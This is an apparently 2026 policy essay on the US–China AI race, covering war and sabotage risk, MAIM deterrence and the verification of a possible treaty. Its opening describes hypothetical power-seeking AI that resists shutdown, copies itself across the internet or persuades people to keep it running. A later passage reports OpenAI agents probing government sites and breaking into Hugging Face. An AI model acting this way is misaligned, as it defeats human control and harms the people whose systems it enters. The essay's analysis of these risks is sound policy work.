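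A superintelligent system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running, and the US government would have no special control over it just because it was built in America.

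The likelihood of this is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. The evidence of rule-breaking since then comes from systems far weaker than superintelligence.

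Losing control of a superintelligence matters greatly to the national interest even if it is unlikely, because the United States might then be unable to deter its adversary or recover. If it lost the race to China, it could still do the first and would have a chance at the second, unless the Chinese lead became permanent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials may come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they find falling behind unacceptable.

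Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the danger can return at each stage of AI development, including long after the first AGI. A country that won the race could control its first AGI and still lose control of a successor, especially if it was hurrying to protect its lead. They also expect competition to make people hand over more and more decisions to AI, even to systems that follow instructions, until human control of the economy or the government is mostly nominal. An American victory that ended this way would fail on self-government as well as safety.

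Smaller losses of control can harm Americans long before that. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

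## How a race could lead to sabotage or war

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could be dangerous to build, because a rival that expected it might attack before it was finished. This possibility is central to Katzke and Futerman's case against racing. They ask what Chinese leaders would do if the United States were about to build superintelligence first and they, too, believed it could overwhelm a nuclear power.

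### Why the country behind might strike first

Suppose Washington expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage. Beijing can read the same essays and watch the same data centers go up, so it comes to expect the same. Washington might promise to leave China alone afterwards, but Beijing could not enforce that promise. Attacking the American project while China can still defend itself may then look better to Beijing than depending on American goodwill later.

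Political scientists call the trouble with that promise a commitment problem. Two countries may both prefer a deal to a war and still fail to reach one, because the country growing stronger will later be able to break the deal. Even a sincere promise offers little assurance, since a future president may want something different. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States might bind itself by building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much. Beijing would also need a way to check that the AI had the rule.

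Some advocates of an American lead have made it harder to reassure China. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid a similar collapse.

A related problem, the security dilemma, can arise even when neither country wants to dominate the other. One country takes a step to protect itself, the other can't tell whether the step is defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Better information about intentions would ease a security dilemma but would not solve a commitment problem, in which the weaker country fears what the stronger one may want later.

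A hypothetical calculation shows what a Chinese attack would depend on. Let China's present security be worth 100 to its leaders, and suppose they expect to keep 20 under American dominance. Let *q* be the chance that the American project will bring dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *L* the expected loss from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if 80*qs* is greater than *L*. If *q* and *s* are both 50 percent, the expected gain from attacking is 20, so an expected loss of 25 deters China. If *q* rises to 90 percent, the gain is 36 and China attacks. But if the United States could credibly promise to leave China with 70 instead of 20, the gain would fall to 13.5 and China would not attack.

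So the more firmly Beijing believes the American theory of decisive advantage, the more dangerous it is for Washington to act on that theory.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, it might hide its progress from them, or they might think they had a good chance of winning the race. They argue that the first removes the reason to race, because a rival that doesn't understand superintelligence isn't competing to build it. (An advocate of racing could answer that the rival may understand later, so it is better to finish before then.) Hiding the project would be very hard, given the data centers, electricity and supply chains it would need. And a rival that thinks it has a good chance of winning must be close behind, which leaves the United States no time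 to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal American research, racing helps China keep up. But if American security stops them, Beijing loses a peaceful way to catch up and has more reason to attack. Very tight security would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

### Whether China would attack

AI probably could not defeat a nuclear deterrent, but a false belief that it could might still start a war. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses this danger in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for stability than how close it really is.

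China would probably notice an American sprint. It has capable spies, and Delaney expects any takeoff in AI capability to last months or years, long enough for Beijing to see the trend. But while spies can learn what a laboratory's model can do now, it is much harder to predict how its successors will affect the balance of power. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who have never dealt with such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This skepticism may be fading, since the Communist Party's theoretical journal discussed an intelligence explosion in November 2026.

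Beijing might also never face an obvious moment of decision. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, and even the automation of AI research would happen gradually. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that this kind of uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

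If China decided to act, it would have many options. Delaney ranks them from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, covert sabotage of cables and power connections, assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion could wreck electronics across the continental United States. He counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. That delay would use up most of the present American lead if Chinese laboratories could keep advancing on their own in the meantime.

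Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But American AI companies have many facilities, and Mueller thinks crippling them by force would take much more than a few low-casualty strikes. The United States could also move training underground or spread it over distant sites, at considerable cost. Sabotage can also work without destroying anything. If Chinese agents planted a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claimed to have, the Pentagon might not dare to rely on it.

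The best reason to doubt an open attack is the likely retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Past decisions about preventive strikes support this doubt. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 but held back, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

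Governments sometimes take such risks when they see no acceptable alternative. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, and Rendall and colleagues cite American willingness to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Covert sabotage is much harder to deter than open attack because a government that expects to stay hidden has little to fear from threats of punishment. Mueller adds that if a government has almost nothing to lose by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even with a tiny chance of success. Sabotage is therefore a far more likely result of a race than war is. It could still lead to war if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook a limited operation for the start of a larger one.

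Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low. They also find that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument, which focuses on the losing country. A country that had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better means of attack, so the United States could win the race and then feel driven to start a war to stay ahead. American debate already includes the idea of striking Chinese data centers if China came close to AGI first.

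A race could also make war more likely even if nobody planned a preventive attack. Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn violent. Countries can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

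Fast military AI would also leave leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. James Fearon doubts that better odds from AI would lead a leader to coolly plan a nuclear first strike. He sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to fire.

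### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of attack could keep any country from making a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals' survival is threatened whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control, so the rivals will try to disable it. A country that knows this has reason not to begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a few months earlier, would typically end in extreme escalation.

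*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and suggests that it may arise by default. Countries would first launch cyberattacks or corrupt a rival's models, and in extreme cases would destroy data centers or chip supply chains. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it.

American supporters of this idea can point out that it would also restrain China, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it a promising alternative to racing.

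Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States gets superintelligence alone at 70 percent. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will attack effectively enough to cause a six-month delay. If it does, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is about 17 percent. All three probabilities are personal guesses, and much of that 17 percent might be hacking and covert sabotage, but it is a large risk to leave out of a case for racing.

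Critics object that MAIM has no clear red line, because training a slightly larger model is not an unmistakable event the way a nuclear attack is. Delaney's partial answer is that vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also begin with small attacks to show how seriously it took the matter.

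The standoff might also become less stable as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and cyber defenses could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, an arrangement they call dangerously unstable.

The hardest part of MAIM for Washington to accept is that American laboratories must stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work might put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also let China steal American models, and Congress seems very unlikely to vote for such a policy.

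MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how rivals might respond to a bid for dominance than as a way to keep the peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple.

One advantage of resilience is that it does little to threaten China. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller favors measures that support deterrence without undermining reassurance. One is the ability to identify who carried out a cyberattack, which makes punishment more credible and retaliation against the wrong country less likely. He warns that a government can't fully pursue every approach at once, since protecting its data centers conflicts with leaving them exposed to reassure a rival.

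### Whether faster development could be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the opening essay of the same volume that faster development could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period before it.

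Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what economic damage sanctions would do at home. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems, rather than share a single one under the United Nations, and agree on common ways to test them. Rivals might then at least share some expectations about where a crisis was heading.

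Her argument depends on moderate openness, in which governments can observe test results and the scale of training even if the models stay secret. She admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival hides. This is a serious problem for anyone using her argument to defend racing, because a country seeking a decisive advantage has strong reasons for secrecy.

Openness also eases the security dilemma more than the commitment problem. China would relax if it could see that the American project was harmless, but if it could see exactly when it would lose its deterrent, it would know how long it had left to attack. In the hypothetical calculation above, China attacked because it had become surer that the American project would succeed.

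Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long, ambiguous period to shorten. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, that period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly reduce the time for testing and diplomacy. Much of what Kreps recommends, such as tracking computing power and publishing evaluations, doesn't require any country to speed up.

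### What past arms races show

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with three (4 percent) of the other 71.

Other researchers soon challenged the result. Erich Weede objected that Wallace had counted each pair of warring countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases, measured military buildups differently and found a much weaker connection between buildups and war in 86 disputes. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

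Susan Sample later found that mutual buildups made disputes more likely to escalate before the Second World War, but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons are one likely reason.

All three studies begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that passed without a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, whose 2005 paper Katzke and Futerman cite, avoided this problem by starting with long-standing rivals. They found that arms races between rivals were associated with more disputes and wars.

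It is hard to tell how much of the connection between arms races and war is cause and effect. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, and a quarrel over territory can lead to both a buildup and a war. Researchers can compare rivals with similar quarrels, but they can't measure what leaders privately expected. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War. Britain had largely won the race by 1912, and the war began two years later with a crisis in the Balkans. The naval race helped make the two countries enemies, but historians still disagree about how much it contributed to the war.

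The studies also measure military spending, while most spending on frontier AI is commercial. Sample's results are somewhat reassuring about a race between two nuclear powers, but that reassurance probably depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work, so someone who expects AI to defeat deterrence can't rely on it.

### What war games show

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. According to Katzke and Futerman, the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players had run into the commitment problem on their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that, without a treaty protecting other countries' autonomy, the country behind may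 see the leader's deployment of powerful AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking.

The players also made international agreements, though these often came under strain.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, China steals an American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little serious damage, and the Pentagon begins planning strikes on Chinese data centers. The project had run about 25 tabletop exercises before publication. These helped it think through how each side might respond, but the plot is a forecast rather than a record of the exercises' results.

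Games like these can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked, but they can't show how likely it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what facilitators noticed over four years, so the word "regularly" can't be converted into a real-world probability. Players are also told that transformative AI is coming, which removes much of the doubt that might hold back a real government, and they don't suffer the real consequences of starting a war.

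A better test would randomly assign players to games that differ only in whether a treaty protects the losing country. If players attacked much less often under the treaty, that would be some evidence that a believable promise of restraint can reduce the temptation to strike first.

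## Whether an agreement with China could be reached and checked

People who favor racing usually reject an agreement with China because they expect Beijing to refuse one, or to sign it and cheat. If they are right, the United States would get nothing in return for restraint, which is the second premise of their case. The 2026 talks offer some evidence on whether Beijing would refuse. Whether it could cheat depends mostly on what the agreement limits, because some kinds of AI work are much easier to hide than others.

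### What an agreement could limit

A limit on releasing dangerous models would be the easiest to check. The two countries might agree, for example, that no developer may publish a model's parameters until tests show that the model can't carry out cyberattacks on its own. If a Chinese company broke the rule, American evaluators could download the model and discover the violation within days. By then thousands of people might have copies, and nobody could take them back. The rule would also leave companies free to build dangerous models and keep them private.

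Beijing may want a limit like this for its own protection. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin in November 2026, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

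A cap on large training runs would do more to slow a race. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months, so it leaves physical traces. Most verification research concerns this kind of limit.

Automated AI research is much harder to police because agents that write code and run small experiments use the same chips and software as agents that work for paying customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the agents' instructions and code, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Nobody has a tested way to do this without exposing those secrets.

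Limits on military use are the hardest to check. A software setting and a standing order determine whether an officer must approve a strike, and a commander can change both in minutes. An inspector who visited a drone unit in peacetime would learn little about how it would fight. Governments may still keep a promise to require human approval, since none wants a machine to start a war, but the promise is least reliable during a battle, when waiting for a human might mean losing.

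### Finding the chips

To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors need to know roughly how much computing power each country has. A few companies make nearly all the best chips, so a registry could start with their sales records and track each chip by its serial number.

A hypothetical calculation shows how accurate the count would have to be. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The table shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach the cap. It assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drawing about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

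| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 300,000 | 420 megawatts | 3 months |

A count could therefore miss 10,000 chips at first and still be good enough, but it could not miss 100,000. Newer chips are more powerful, so a registry would have to record computing power as well as the number of chips. The cap would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability each year to a third of the previous year's level, then after two years the 10,000 hidden chips would need less than 11 months to produce a model as good as the original cap allowed.

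The United States doesn't know enough about China's chips to meet that standard. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, Gulf News reports. Most of these chips probably serve ordinary companies rather than a secret state project. Under a treaty, China would have a reason to declare them if the United States promised not to seize them or punish their owners.

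Counting China's AI chips is getting harder as China makes more of its own. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American sales records will cover less of China's computing power each year, and inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese chip factories.

Electricity use provides a separate check. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a substation, large transformers and rows of cooling equipment, all visible to satellites. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the capacity of large American data centers. This method can find big sites, but it can't show what they are computing, and a government could put a cluster beside an aluminum smelter to disguise the cluster's power use.

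It could also divide the chips among many small buildings. Training over long distances used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method, DiLoCo, that cut this traffic about 500-fold in small experiments. Hiding a large training run this way would still be slow and awkward, and each extra site would give inspectors another chance to find it.

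### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data center would need to distinguish permitted work from banned training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of every training run. Inspectors would then sample some of the chips, match their fingerprints to the records, and rerun short stretches of training to check whether the records were accurate.

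The sample can be small. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips were secretly working on a banned run, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million. But the method doesn't find undeclared chips, and it works only if nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Reruns also seldom match the original exactly, because chips add up numbers in slightly different orders. A cheat could try to hide within the tolerance inspectors allow for this. Chipmakers don't yet build this kind of logging into their products.

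Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the answer came from at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a machine closer to the server. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025.

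China has reason to distrust anything Americans build into a chip, because if Washington can monitor a chip's work, it might also be able to switch the chip off. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed compulsory tracking of chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor".

Separate devices that engineers from both countries had examined would be easier to accept. They could be attached to the cables between servers to measure traffic. Training one model across thousands of chips usually moves far more data between machines than answering customers does, so heavy traffic would suggest training. Reinforcement learning weakens this test, because a model attempting practice problems produces traffic much like that of a model serving customers.

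People can report what instruments miss. A secret frontier project would need hundreds of skilled researchers. If each of 500 researchers had an independent 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 percent. That calculation is too optimistic for China, where informers face severe punishment and the state can isolate a whole project. An agreement could help by guaranteeing inspectors private interviews and offering informers asylum, but Cold War evidence, discussed below, is discouraging.

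*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these methods and concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people. It also warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A treaty signed now could therefore use little more than satellites, sales records and visits to declared sites.

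### How good the checks would have to be

No treaty can guarantee that inspectors will catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviets for President Reagan, asked only that the United States be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. An American lead in AI makes this standard easier to meet, because China would have to catch up before cheating could put it ahead.

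The scores from the original prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of how reliable inspections would have to be to deter cheating. Racing alone scored 4, joint restraint 3 and a mutual race 2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, and both countries then go back to racing, cheating has an expected score of 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. That is less than the 3 for joint restraint if *d* is above one half, so inspections would have to catch cheating in time only slightly more than half the time.

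If being the only side to get superintelligence is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch more than 87.5 percent of cheating attempts. So people who believe most strongly that superintelligence would give one side a decisive advantage are right to demand the strictest checks. If both sides also fear losing control of what they build, cheating becomes less attractive and weaker checks are enough.

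The claim that China could always cheat is therefore too broad. It is close to true for limits on military software and automated research. But an open violation of a ban on releasing certain models would be obvious almost at once, and a training cap could be checkable within a few years if both countries paid for the engineering and let each other's inspectors in.

### Germ weapons and missiles

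In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly worked on germ weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned the extent of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

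The Soviet germ weapons program is the skeptics' best case. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on an enormous scale, and kept most of the program's employees quiet for 15 years, so the calculation about whistleblowers looks too hopeful. With AI, as with germ weapons, a legitimate laboratory can also look very much like a forbidden one. In 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put American commercial secrets at risk. American AI companies would have the same complaint about inspectors in their data centers.

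The comparison with germ weapons fits automated research and small, efficient models better than it fits large training runs. Unlike a germ weapons plant, a large training run needs 100,000 rare chips and its own electrical substation.

Optimists point to nuclear arms control, where Washington and Moscow reached and checked agreements even though they distrusted each other throughout and each could destroy the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and relied on satellites to count them. Under a treaty signed in 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live outside a missile factory. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 until February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

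The Soviets cheated on these agreements too. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The violation never gave the Soviets a usable defense, so the checks passed Nitze's test.

Negotiators reached the 1963 test ban partly by leaving out what they couldn't check. The treaty banned explosions in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It permitted underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. An AI treaty that followed the same principle would start with model releases and very large training runs and mostly leave out how each army uses its software.

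China's record gives the optimists less support. It has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, but neither country created a way to check compliance. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

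Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) noted that the meeting might prove a turning point or a forgotten photo opportunity. Their joint statement covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

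American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their first such statement, but it did not restrict anything either country was known to be planning and included no way to verify compliance.

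Contact resumed in 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to new AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former American officials quoted there supported the talks because they expected them to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Including AI in the trade talks gets it attention from senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay the AI dialogue.

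At the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither statement limited what anyone may build. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

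An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a similar example in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an "incident" and who will answer on each side. Beijing seemed to have similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the next session to define serious risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one, according to Wallstreetcn's preview of the November agenda, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

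In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they reached an understanding on military AI instead. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

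This understanding goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

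The next formal session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. Officials have not publicly reported exchanging testing methods.

Channels like these can easily lapse. China suspended regular military talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. By late 2026 the two sides were meeting twice a year again. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but that differing views within the American government had slowed progress.

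The record is evidence against the claim that Beijing refuses to talk about AI. It doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit that required it to give something up, because Washington has not proposed one. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan said before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is probably right, but American reluctance is at least as much to blame as Chinese reluctance.

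### Lead first or negotiate first

Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large. If China had little hope of winning, it would give up less by accepting limits, and the United States would have more to offer in return. Critics answer that a country that is far behind won't sign an agreement that keeps it behind, and will wait until it can bargain as an equal.

A hypothetical calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose catching up is worth 100 to Beijing and staying second is worth 30. If the race is close and China has a 40 percent chance of catching up, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30, or 58. If China is far behind and has a 10 percent chance, racing is worth 37. Beijing would then reject an agreement worth 50 in a close race but accept it when far behind, as Anthropic expects. But if Washington responded to its larger lead by offering terms worth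 only 35, Beijing would refuse those too. It would also wait if it expected better Chinese chips to raise its chances to 40 percent again within a few years.

The Cold War offers examples of each. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan when America alone had the bomb, and they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, after catching up in numbers. The 1987 treaty fits Anthropic's view better. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and four years later they agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles if the United States destroyed 846. The American missiles worked as leverage because Reagan had offered from the start to give them up. An AI lead that Washington intends to keep forever would not provide the same leverage.

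Events in 2026 give some support to tightening chip controls while negotiating with China. Beijing called the new rule on rented computing, released in November, "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen that month, and officials expected another meeting in December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the chip rules and political change in Washington could undo the improvement in relations, so it is too early to say that the controls did no diplomatic harm.

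The American lead has had a mixed effect on Washington's willingness to negotiate. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Trump gave the lead as his reason for sharing nothing. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. A checked agreement requires that kind of opening, including Chinese inspectors in American data centers. If every increase in the lead makes an American president less willing to open up, a strategy of building a lead first and negotiating later may never reach the negotiations.

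Waiting also makes an agreement harder to verify. China's chips are easiest to count while most of the good ones come from American designers and a few allied factories, but the export controls that lengthen America's lead are pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips. This is a good reason to start joint work on monitoring devices now, even if Washington wants to put off bargaining over limits until its lead is larger. Neither side would have to slow its AI development during that work.

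### An agreement compared with pacing by allies

The United States could also slow down without an agreement with China, by setting a common pace for American laboratories and keeping chip controls in place with its allies. This could begin much sooner than a negotiated slowdown. The US-Soviet talks that produced the 1972 arms limits took two and a half years, and those that produced the 1987 treaty took six, with an interruption.

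If the United States slows down alone, it can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. The estimates given earlier suggest that a moderate slowdown might use up little of that lead if the United States also tightened its controls, while a halt of a year or more could use up all of it. A slowdown under an agreement that China kept could last much longer, and it would also reduce the danger from Chinese laboratories, which American restraint alone does little to address. But if China cheated without being detected, the United States would be worse off than if it had slowed down alone and kept watching Chinese progress, because it would have relaxed in the false belief that China was complying.

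A domestic limit on the pace of AI development and a treaty with China can support each other. American companies, like the two governments, don't trust one another to slow down, so a domestic limit would need much of the same monitoring. The United States could test chip logs and traffic meters in its own data centers, where a failure would matter less, before relying on them in China.

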